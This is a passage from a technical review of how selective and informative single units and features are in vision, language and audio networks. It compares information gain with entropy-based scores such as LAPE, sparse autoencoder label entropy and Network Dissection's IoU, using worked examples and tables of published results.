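| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | congenital malformations | 5th | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | transport accidents | 7th | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or transfer to intensive care | transport accidents | 1st | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

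The results were significant for two of the four tasks. The highest selectivity that Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, which they describe as moderate, and they conclude that they found no grandmother cells. Most neurons were neither selective for a diagnosis nor unusually informative about one.

The neuron in the last row is another example of a mismatch between information and selectivity. It carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the model, but it also ranked high for enough other diagnoses to lower its selectivity to 0.30.

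The test assumes the scores are independent across neurons and diagnoses, but neurons in the same network influence each other and patients often have several related conditions. The p-values should therefore be read with some caution. TabPFN was also not predicting these diagnoses, so the study measures selectivity for a concept and doesn't show how much information a neuron carries about the label TabPFN was predicting.

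### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many image models. They cut an image into patches and process them together, so a unit produces one activation per patch. To get a single number for the image, researchers have to combine these activations, much as they average a convolutional feature map over its grid.

*Feature contamination* (2024) applied an adjusted version of the selectivity index to the last block of a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. That block uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that can output slightly negative numbers. Class averages can therefore be negative too, so the index is not guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1.

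These models also seem to move from simple properties to specific ones with depth. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four 12-block vision transformers. They automatically labelled each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common words best matched the images that activated it most strongly. In the first layers, the reliably labelled neurons had fewer than 100 different labels, many of them colours. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons were labelled "green". The number of different labels roughly doubled by the late layers, where most labels were objects, animals and plants, and most appeared only once or twice.

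Mohan and Naganoor (2026), in *IRIS*, found that units in the deeper layers of vision transformers are less selective for edge orientation. This matches the late decline of edge information in VGG-16, although selectivity for orientation isn't the same as information about it. The training objective affected the pattern more than model size did.

There are also signs of class-specific units near the output. *ReMem* (2025) found that the ten neurons in a vision transformer's top block that most affected its output seemed highly predictive of the class. The evidence is pictures of what activates each neuron, and these neurons were chosen for their influence, so the result doesn't show what a typical neuron in that block does.

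Dravid and colleagues measured how the selectivity of neurons changes with the size of a vision model. They sampled neurons from models of different sizes, gave the AI model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron, and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As model size increased, the share of neurons judged to have one feature rose among those with close counterparts in an independently trained model and fell among the rest. The number of neurons with counterparts grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so they make up a smaller share of larger models. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many with counterparts.

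These studies describe what excites a unit, which is the same kind of evidence that precision gives. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closer to measuring information gain. It calculates the mutual information between whether a feature of the model is active and the position of the patch in the image, to find features that respond to particular places. This is the information gain of an on/off unit, with positions in place of classes. Each image supplies a patch at every position, so it is easy to estimate how often the feature is active at each one. With 1,000 classes instead, each image would count towards only one class, and the counting error would be as large as it is for convolutional networks.

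## Choosing units by the entropy of their class profile

To find specialised units in a large model, researchers often use a simpler score than information gain. It depends only on how often a unit fires for each class, and it is low when most of the firing comes from a few classes. They have used it on language, audio and image models, usually to pick out a small set of units for closer study.

### What the score measures

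Let r_c be a unit's firing rate for class c, the share of that class's inputs on which the unit fires. The C rates together are the unit's class profile. Dividing each rate by the sum of all the rates turns the profile into a probability distribution, and the class-profile entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

$$q_c = \frac{r_c}{\sum_{c'} r_{c'}}, \qquad H_{profile} = -\sum_c q_c\log_2 q_c$$

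The entropy of a unit's class profile is 0 if the unit fires for only one class and log2 C if it fires equally often for all C classes.

When the classes are equally frequent, the scaled rates have a direct meaning. By Bayes' rule, the share of class c among the inputs on which the unit fires is

$$P(Y=c \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{\frac{1}{C}\,r_c}{\sum_{c'}\frac{1}{C}\,r_{c'}} = q_c$$

The factor 1/C cancels, so the class-profile entropy equals the uncertainty about the label that remains when the unit fires. Subtracting this entropy from log2 C gives the information that firing provides about the label.

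The two quantities differ when the classes are unequal in size. In the earlier example with three dogs for every cat, the unit fired on all the cats and a third of the dogs. Its rates of 1 and 1/3 scale to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a class-profile entropy of 0.81 bits. But half of the images that make it fire show cats and half show dogs, so the uncertainty about the class when the unit fires is 1 bit.

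For equally frequent classes, the information gain is

$$I(U;Y) = \bar r\,\big(\log_2 C - H_{profile}\big) + (1-\bar r)\,\big(\log_2 C - H(Y|\text{silent})\big)$$

where r̄ is the unit's average firing rate over all classes. The class-profile entropy leaves out both r̄ and what the unit's silence reveals about the label.

The ladybird unit shows how much this matters. Its rates, 1 for ladybirds and 0.002 for each of the other 999 classes, add up to 2.998, so the ladybird class gets 0.334 of the scaled profile and every other class gets 1/1,499. The entropy is

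$$0.334\log_2\frac{1}{0.334} + 0.666\log_2 1499 \approx 0.53 + 7.03 = 7.56 \text{ bits}$$

When the unit fires, 7.56 of the original 9.97 bits of uncertainty about the class remain. But it fires on only 0.3% of images, so firing contributes 0.0072 bits to its average information gain of about 0.009 bits. The rest comes from images on which it doesn't fire.

Dividing all those rates by 100 would leave the scaled profile unchanged, so the class-profile entropy would still be 7.56 bits, but the gain would fall to less than a hundredth of its original value. The table compares these two units with error-free units, all with 1,000 equally frequent classes.

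| Unit | Share of images on which it fires | Class-profile entropy, in bits | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for one class | 0.1% | 0 | 0.011 |
| Ladybird unit | 0.3% | 7.56 | 0.0087 |
| Ladybird unit, all rates a hundred times lower | 0.003% | 7.56 | 0.00007 |
| Fires for 500 classes | 50% | 8.97 | 1 |
| Fires for 999 classes | 99.9% | 9.96 | 0.011 |

If a unit fires for every example of k classes and for no others, its class-profile entropy is log2 k. As k increases to half the number of classes, both this entropy and the information gain rise. Within that range, selecting the units with the lowest entropy therefore selects those with the lowest gain.

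### Language-specific neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced this score for language models in *Language-Specific Neurons* and called it language activation probability entropy (LAPE). The classes are languages, and each input is a token (a word or part of a word). A neuron fires on a token if the output of its activation function is above zero.

Each model processed 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. Because each language had the same number of tokens, the entropy of a neuron's class profile is the uncertainty about which language a token comes from, given that the neuron fired on it. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, has about 2.29 million neurons.

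They select a neuron if it is among the 1% with the lowest entropy and its firing rate for at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, that threshold was 0.515. The neuron counts as specific to every language for which its rate is above the threshold.

The second condition restores some of the information that the entropy leaves out. A neuron that fires on 1% of French tokens and on nothing else has an entropy of 0, the best possible score, but its information gain is only about 0.004 of a possible 2.81 bits. A neuron that fires only for French and just passes the threshold has a gain of about 0.24 bits.

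Tang and colleagues then fixed the selected neurons at zero. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this made the model worse at predicting text mainly in the language whose neurons they had removed. They also tried computing entropy from average activation instead of firing rate, but removing the neurons selected this way for one language sometimes harmed another. Choosing the neurons that fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern by language.

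They asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored its answers from 1 to 10. The last column below gives the lowest score that resulted from removing another language's neurons.

| Language of the question | All neurons | Random neurons removed | Its own neurons removed | Another language's neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
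| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Removing a language's own neurons always did the most damage, but for French and Spanish, removing the other language's neurons did almost as much. The neuron counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, but only about 23,000 of these neurons are distinct, so each belongs to 1.5 languages on average. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the rule treats a neuron as specific to several languages at once as long as its entropy is low.

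The random neurons are a weak comparison, because most neurons fire much less often than the selected ones and removing them changes less. However, removing the neurons that fired on almost every token also caused no language-specific damage, so frequent firing alone doesn't explain the results.

There were surprisingly few English neurons, 836 compared with 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer specialised neurons for it. It is also possible that many neurons the model uses for English also fire on other languages, which would give them a high entropy and exclude them.

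Later studies have applied the same two-part rule elsewhere. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses it for programming languages, with firing thresholds of 0.531 and 0.554 in two models, and warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. Selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy also always produces some "specific" neurons, even if no neuron in the model has particularly low entropy.

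### Emotions in speech

A comparison on emotions suggests that the rate condition matters a great deal. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three models that take speech as input and answer questions about it. They measured how often each neuron fired for each emotion and used four scores to choose neurons from those rates. They then removed the top 0.5% of neurons for an emotion and measured how much worse the model became at recognising that emotion.

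The first score was the firing rate itself, and the second was the class-profile entropy. The third, the mean difference, was the distance between a neuron's rate for the emotion and its average rate for all emotions. The fourth, the margin, was the gap between its highest and second-highest rates. The table shows the change in accuracy on the emotion whose neurons were removed, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of speech.

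| Model | Random | Firing rate | Class-profile entropy | Mean difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.3 | −7.6 | +1.0 | −13.1 | −13.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −13.6 | −11.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.1 | −34.6 | −6.5 | −15.2 | −14.6 |

In two of the three models, removing the neurons chosen by entropy had about as little effect as removing random ones. Removing the neurons with the highest firing rates did more damage in two models, but it harmed the other emotions just as much as the target one. The neurons chosen by mean difference or by margin mattered mainly for one emotion.

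The likely reason is that both of these scores use the raw firing rates, while the entropy first scales them to sum to one. Suppose there are five emotions. One neuron fires on 0.1% of the tokens in angry speech and never otherwise. Another fires on 60% of the tokens in angry speech and 30% of those for each other emotion. The first neuron has an entropy of 0 and the second has 2.25 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32, so the entropy ranks the first far ahead. But the first neuron's margin is only 0.001, compared with 0.3 for the second, and its information gain is about a hundredth as large.

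*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) first collects a pool of low-entropy neurons, which tend to respond to few emotions. The pool contains up to five times as many neurons as the method needs. It then selects the neurons in the pool that fire most often for the target emotion.

### A general-purpose audio model

In the February 2026 study *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Takao Kawamura, Daisuke Niizumi and Nobutaka Ono applied the measure to a vision transformer trained on audio recordings. The model learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of the recordings. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. The researchers compared it with a network of the same design trained on labelled recordings.

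After excluding the least active 5% of neurons, they kept the 1% with the lowest class-profile entropy, or the lowest 2% for two collections with about 50 types of sound. They then counted a neuron as specific to a class if its firing rate for that class was in the top 5%. They did this for eight collections of recordings that included everyday noises, speech, music and single notes.

On average, the model trained without labels had 102 specific neurons per class, and nearly every class had some. The model trained with labels had 55 per class, and 87% of the classes had some. On VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrities' voices, the model trained with labels had specific neurons for only 49% of the classes, while the model trained without labels had them for every class.

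The counts also show that the name "class-specific" fits the neurons only loosely. On a collection of speech in six languages, there were 199 specific neurons per language, or about 1,195 in total. The 1% cut-off allows at most 369 different neurons, so on average each one was specific to at least 3.2 languages. A neuron can have one of the lowest entropies in a model and still fire often for half the classes. A neuron that fired for exactly three of the six languages would carry 1 bit of information about the language, compared with 0.65 bits for a neuron that fired for only one.

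Kawamura and colleagues were interested in this sharing because it might show which properties of sound the neurons respond to. They measured the overlap between two classes as the number of neurons specific to both, divided by the number specific to either. They found that:

- German and English shared relatively many neurons, as did Spanish, French, Italian and Russian.
- "Train" shared more neurons with "wind" than with the train class in another collection, possibly because recordings of trains often contain wind noise.
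- Anger and happiness, both high-energy emotions, shared more neurons than most other pairs of emotions.
- "Classical" and "jazz" shared more neurons than other pairs of musical genres.

They then removed the neurons that two classes shared and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. Removing the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Removing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

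The result for music was odder. The model had classified every "classical" and "jazz" recording correctly, and removing their 26 shared neurons mainly improved accuracy on "country" and "pop". Removing random neurons had no effect. The study's explanation is that the model had relied too much on the shared neurons, which had led it to misclassify some recordings. That is possible, but the collection has only 100 recordings per genre, and only some of those are used for testing, so a few recordings could account for the change.

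In both experiments, the chosen neurons affected the answers more than random neurons did. This doesn't establish that low entropy is the reason, because the selection rule also requires a high firing rate, and the random neurons did not have to meet that condition.

### Label entropy of sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites one layer's activations as a sum of learned patterns. It has a very large set of patterns but uses only a few for each input. The strength of each pattern is a number like a unit's activation, and researchers call this number a latent or a feature.

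Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder. It turned the 768 activations for each image patch into 49,152 latents. They then scored the latents by label entropy, a measure from earlier work on image models.

For each latent, they collected the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly and added up its activation for each label. They divided these sums by their total to get a probability for each label, and computed the entropy:

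$$\text{prob}_c = \frac{\text{sum}_c}{\sum_{c'}\text{sum}_{c'}}, \qquad \text{label entropy} = -\sum_c \text{prob}_c\log \text{prob}_c$$

A label entropy of 0 means that all the strongest pictures have the same label.

This resembles the class-profile entropy, but it weights each image by the strength of the activation instead of counting firings, and it uses only the images with the strongest activations. It is therefore closer to precision, or to the earlier index that counts how many classes the top 100 images come from.

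Among 60 randomly chosen pictures that make the ladybird unit fire, about 20 show ladybirds and nearly all the other 40 have labels that differ from one another. The label entropy is therefore about 4.5 bits, out of a maximum of 5.9 for 60 pictures, while the class-profile entropy is 7.56 bits. If the unit's activation on false alarms were 0.9 instead of 1, the label entropy would fall to 0 and the class-profile entropy would not change.

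Besides label entropy, Lim and colleagues recorded how often each latent was active and its average strength when active. Many latents with high label entropy that were rarely and weakly active had no recognisable meaning. Among the latents they could interpret, those with low label entropy usually responded to something specific, such as a single class, while those with high label entropy could respond to a style shared by pictures of many classes. One latent responded to the word "milk" in a picture. A latent with high label entropy may therefore respond to nothing in particular, or respond consistently to something other than the labels.

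Lim and colleagues also tested which latents CLIP needed to classify ImageNet pictures. CLIP classified 68.3% of the pictures correctly with its original activations and 64.8% with activations rebuilt from all the latents. Removing the latents that were most often active for a class greatly reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of random latents, or of those most often active across the whole dataset, had little effect. This shows that some latents matter for particular classes, but it doesn't test label entropy, because Lim and colleagues chose the latents by how often they were active.

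Other studies use entropy to choose which neurons to examine. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ranks CLIP neurons by the entropy of the features in the images that activate them most strongly, and starts with the lowest. It describes neurons that respond similarly to many features as less informative for its analysis. Starting with low-entropy neurons is reasonable when the aim is to find ones that are easy to name, but high-entropy neurons may still carry more information about the class.

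### An entropy that includes every response

*FearCaut-Qwen* (October 2026) ranks neurons by four scores, including an entropy score that is much closer to information gain. The study used 844 photographs to find fear-related neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, divided equally among four classes: fear or threat, happiness, sadness and neutral.

The score, which *FearCaut-Qwen* calls the entropy selector, doesn't ask whether a neuron fires. It sorts the neuron's activation into ten bins, chosen so that each covers about the same share of a preliminary sample. For each bin b, it works out how the four classes divide the photographs and takes the entropy of that division. It then averages these entropies over all ten bins, weighting each by π(b), the share of photographs in it:

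$$1 - \frac{\sum_b \pi(b)\,H(Y|b)}{\log_2 C} = \frac{I(U;Y)}{\log_2 C}$$

When the classes are equally frequent, the sum is the conditional entropy of the label given the binned activation. The score is therefore the information gain divided by the label's total entropy, which is 2 bits for four classes.

The average includes weak activations as well as strong ones, so the score also counts the information a neuron provides by not firing. A neuron that fired for every class except fear would have a class-profile entropy of 1.58 bits out of a possible 2 and would look unselective, while one that fired only for fear would have an entropy of 0. Both would have an information gain of 0.81 bits, so both would score 0.41.

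Because of counting error, a neuron with no information about the class would appear to have about 0.023 bits, or a score of about 0.01. This error would matter only if the best neurons carried little more than that.

The study also wanted neurons that were informative in favour of a particular emotion, which information gain doesn't measure. It therefore multiplied the score by a sign, positive if the neuron favoured the target emotion e and negative if it didn't:

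$$\text{sgn}\Big(\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(e|b) - \frac{1}{C}\Big)$$

As printed, the formula gives every neuron a score of 0 when the classes are equally frequent. The sum is the average share of the target emotion over all the photographs, which is then always 1/C, so the expression in brackets is 0. The rankings presumably came from a different sign rule, such as one that compares the neuron's average activation for the target emotion with its average for the others.

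The entropy selector agreed poorly with the other three scores, which used differences in average activation and how often a neuron was among the most active in its layer. The overlap between the neurons chosen by any two scores was at most 0.03, so two lists of 100 neurons would have at most about six in common. The faulty sign can't explain the poor agreement, because the three scores that don't use it agreed just as poorly with one another.

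The study combined the four rankings and kept 256 neurons for fear. Fixing them at zero reduced the share of fearful photographs that the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, while the other three classes changed by an average of half a point. Unlike the audio study, it also removed neurons with similar average activation from the same layers, which had almost no effect. The damage therefore probably didn't come just from removing very active neurons. But the experiment tested only the combined ranking, so it doesn't show how well the entropy selector works by itself.

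## Concept detectors found by Network Dissection

Network Dissection compares a unit's responses with concepts that people have marked inside pictures, such as snow, a wheel or a striped texture. A concept detector is a unit whose strongest activations overlap the regions of one concept by more than a set amount. Unlike the scores in the previous sections, the method doesn't use the network's class labels, so a concept detector can be selective for one class, many or none.

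### The procedure

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested each feature map of a trained network separately, without retraining the network. They worked in five steps:

1. They merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to the slides of a talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017). Objects, parts and materials have pixel-by-pixel labels, textures and scenes have labels for whole images, and every pixel has one of 11 colour names. Each concept appears in at least ten images.
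2. They ran every image through the network and recorded each unit's feature map. For unit k they then found the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the labelled image, because a map can be as coarse as 13 by 13. The enlargement fills in the missing values by averaging between neighbouring grid points.
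4. They marked every pixel where the enlarged map reached T_k. The marked pixels form an on/off mask, M_k(x).
5. They compared the mask with the region L_c(x) that shows concept c, for every unit and every concept.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the concept's region, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c, because many images have no labels for some categories, such as texture or scene. A unit counts as a detector for c if its IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, Bau and colleagues label it with the one that has the highest IoU. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number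 of different concepts that have at least one detector.

A unit can pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04 even when most of its mask lies outside the concept. For example, if the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 1%, the unit passes when about 12% of its mask lies on the concept. But high scores are hard to get, because a mask this small can cover at most half of that concept, which limits the IoU to 0.5. If a concept covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit with a mask of this size can't reach 0.04, even if the mask lies entirely inside the concept. Among the best published matches in ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, are a train unit with an IoU of 0.293 and a dog unit with 0.216. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

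Paid raters also checked the names by looking at the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the responsible patches highlighted. For the fifth layer of AlexNet, the raters thought 71% of the names from Network Dissection fitted most of the patches, compared with 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that first-layer units respond to.

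### Detectors by layer, architecture and training task

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, counts, for each layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene, the units whose human-written descriptions other raters accepted. These counts therefore don't depend on Broden or the IoU cut-off.

| Layer | Units | With an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
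|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. Even in the fifth layer, only 21 units correspond to whole scenes, although the network's task was to name scenes.

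*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in VGG-16, a 16-layer scene classifier, using an updated method. The mask covered 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and a segmentation program marked the concepts instead of human annotators. In the last convolutional layer, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts, 25. Because the method changed, these counts aren't comparable with the 2017 ones. The segmentation program is also imperfect, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

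Architecture and training data both affect the number of detectors. Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, published exact counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer for four networks:

| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Different objects | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
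| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

ResNet has many more detectors than AlexNet, but they detect only about two to four times as many different objects. Part of the difference is due to size, since ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256. Zhou, Bau and colleagues ranked five architectures by unique detectors, from most to fewest: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count may favour large networks. When they divided it by the number of units, VGG came first.

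Several detectors for the same object aren't necessarily redundant, because each can add information that the others lack. Zhou and colleagues found 15 building units in their 2014 scene network, and each seemed to respond to a particular appearance of a building.

The concepts that units match depend heavily on the network's task. In both architectures, training on scenes produced detectors for more kinds of object than training on ImageNet did, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or predicting sounds, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, because its input had no colour.

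### One concept, many classes

In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the four units that mattered most for recognising a "ski resort" were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), *Neuron Interpretation*, removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. But the 365 scene classes also include ski slopes, snowfields, glaciers and igloos. The snow unit should be active for those too, which makes it moderately broad across classes even though it matches one concept.

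The formula for a unit that fires for k of C classes gives the information that the snow unit would carry about the class label if it fired on every picture from ten of the 365 classes and on no others.

| | One-class unit | Snow unit, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 1 | 0.95 |
| Information when it fires, in bits | 8.51 | 5.19 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.027 | 0.18 |

The snow unit provides less information when it fires, but its average gain is nearly seven times as large. If it instead fired less consistently, on 60% of the pictures in each of 20 classes, it would still gain 0.16 bits. Dog detectors in an ImageNet network are a more extreme case, because more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. A unit that fired for exactly 100 of those breeds would gain about 40 times as much as a unit for a single breed.

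Other concepts carry no information about the class. Suppose that people appear in 40% of the pictures of every scene class, and that a unit's mask covers every person exactly and nothing else. The IoU would be 1, the highest possible score, but knowing whether the unit fired would provide 0 bits of information about the class. Conversely, a unit that fired for every indoor scene might provide close to 1 bit, but it would get a low IoU if no concept in Broden matched the regions that activate it.

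The difference arises because IoU depends only on the unit's mask and the concept's region, not on the class label, and the images come from a separate collection, not from the network's training set. To calculate how much information a concept carries about the class, one also needs to know how often the concept occurs in each class. The earlier formula for units that make mistakes then gives the gain of a perfect detector of the concept's presence, if the unit's firing rate in each class is replaced by the share of that class's pictures that contain the concept. The gain is large if the concept appears in nearly all pictures from about half of the classes and in almost none from the others.

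Some evidence suggests that scene networks favour concepts that are useful for many classes. Using a collection of scenes with labelled objects, Zhou and colleagues counted the scene categories for which each object was the most informative. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object, compared with 0.54 for the object's frequency in the pictures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues later found that units important for many classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. Neither result measures how much information a unit carries about the class label.

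A scene classifier can identify one class by combining broad concepts. Snow and houses together are much stronger evidence of a ski resort than either is alone, because snow also occurs on glaciers and houses also occur in villages.

A unit can match a concept well without its firing being a reliable sign of that concept. A VGG-16 network trained only on scene labels, such as "runway" and "hangar", has a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested how well the unit's peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other 998 classes. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else, was 85.6%. If both accuracies were 85.6%, the unit would also fire on about 14% of the photographs from the other classes. With equally frequent classes, only about 1.2% of the photographs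 that made it fire would show airplanes. The bus units that Gale and colleagues tested also had high IoU scores for "bus" but poor precision.

### What a mask at 0.5% of positions can carry

The fixed threshold also limits how much information the mask can contain. An on/off signal can't carry more information about anything than its own entropy. For a mask that is on at 0.5% of positions, this is

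$$h(0.005) = 0.005\log_2 200 + 0.995\log_2\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.045 \text{ bits}$$

So at any one position, the mask carries at most 0.045 bits on average about the class label. In a 1,000-class problem, the mask would reach this limit if it were on everywhere in the pictures of five classes and off in all others. With the 1% threshold of the 2020 study, the limit is 0.081 bits.

The 0.045-bit limit for a single position doesn't apply to a whole picture. Each unit in AlexNet's fifth layer has 169 positions, and its mask is on at an average of 0.85 of them per picture. If a unit's strong responses filled whole pictures, the mask would be on in only 0.5% of pictures, and knowing whether it was on anywhere would still provide at most 0.045 bits. If no picture had more than one strong response, the mask would be on somewhere in about 85% of pictures. Between these extremes, the mask could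 be on somewhere in half the pictures and provide up to 1 bit.

It also doesn't apply to the unit's full activation, which the threshold reduces to on or off. A unit active at half of all positions and one active at 1% both get a mask covering 0.5% of positions. The threshold therefore removes differences in how often units fire, which largely explain why broad units can have a higher information gain than narrow ones.

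A looser threshold lets the mask carry more information, but the concept it matches may change. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the share of positions in the mask from 0.25% to 4%, and at 4% the limit is 0.24 bits per position. More units matched colours and textures at the looser thresholds. At 0.5%, one unit matched "painting" and another matched "horse", but at looser thresholds "brown" was the best match for both. The researchers chose the tight threshold to reveal specific concepts, so the names describe only the units' strongest responses.

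### Rotating a layer's axes

Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that single units match concepts no better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They had found single units in high layers and random combinations of units equally easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene.

A picture's activations at one position in the layer are 256 numbers, f(x), which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Network Dissection* applied a random rotation Q to this space, replacing f(x) with r = Qf(x). Each of the 256 new values is a weighted sum of all the original ones. The paper then dissected the new values as if they were units.

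The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers of the rotation matrix Q, and found fewer detectors with larger rotations. They repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 365 types of scene. The number of detectors dropped in both networks, and it dropped further in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

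Rotation doesn't change what the network can do, because it can be undone exactly. Multiplying r by the transpose of Q gives back f(x), so if the rest of the network computes g(f(x)), a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives identical answers. The information is the same for the same reason. Anyone who knows the 256 rotated values can recover the 256 original ones, and vice versa, so

$$I(Qf(X);Y) = I(f(X);Y)$$

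The extended study also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated values through ordinary training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. The original network had an accuracy of 50.3%, and the retrained networks reached 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it.

Rotation does change how the layer's information is divided between single units. Suppose there are four equally frequent classes, A to D, and two units, u1 and u2. The first outputs 1 for class A and the second outputs 1 for class B, and otherwise they output 0. Turning the axes by 45° gives two new values:

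$$v_1 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

| | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Class B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Classes C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each pair provides 1.5 bits in total, since it identifies A and B but can't separate C from D. But each rotated value provides more information than either original unit. The first is also less selective, with an index of 0.5 instead of 1. The second is positive for B, negative for A and 0 for the others, so it provides all 1.5 bits by itself. Rotating the axes back would reduce the information in each value, so a rotation can change a unit's information in either direction.

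The experiments counted detectors and did not measure information, so it is unclear how the information in AlexNet's single units changed. A value that mixes 256 units with similar weights responds a little to everything. With unlimited precision, it could contain a great deal of information about the label, but very little of that might be measurable with two bins.

The experiment shows that a layer has far more concept detectors along its original axes than along rotated ones. A likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training doesn't treat all rotations of a layer alike. Detectors aren't necessary for good classification, though, since the rotated layer classifies just as well.

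### Detectors and accuracy under different training

Bau and colleagues also trained variants of the same AlexNet to see what else affects the number of detectors. Three repeats with new random starting weights had about as many detectors as the original. Other changes clearly affected the number, often without a matching change in accuracy. The first row of the table repeats the rotation result for comparison.

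| Change to AlexNet | Concept detectors | Accuracy on scenes |
|---|---|---|
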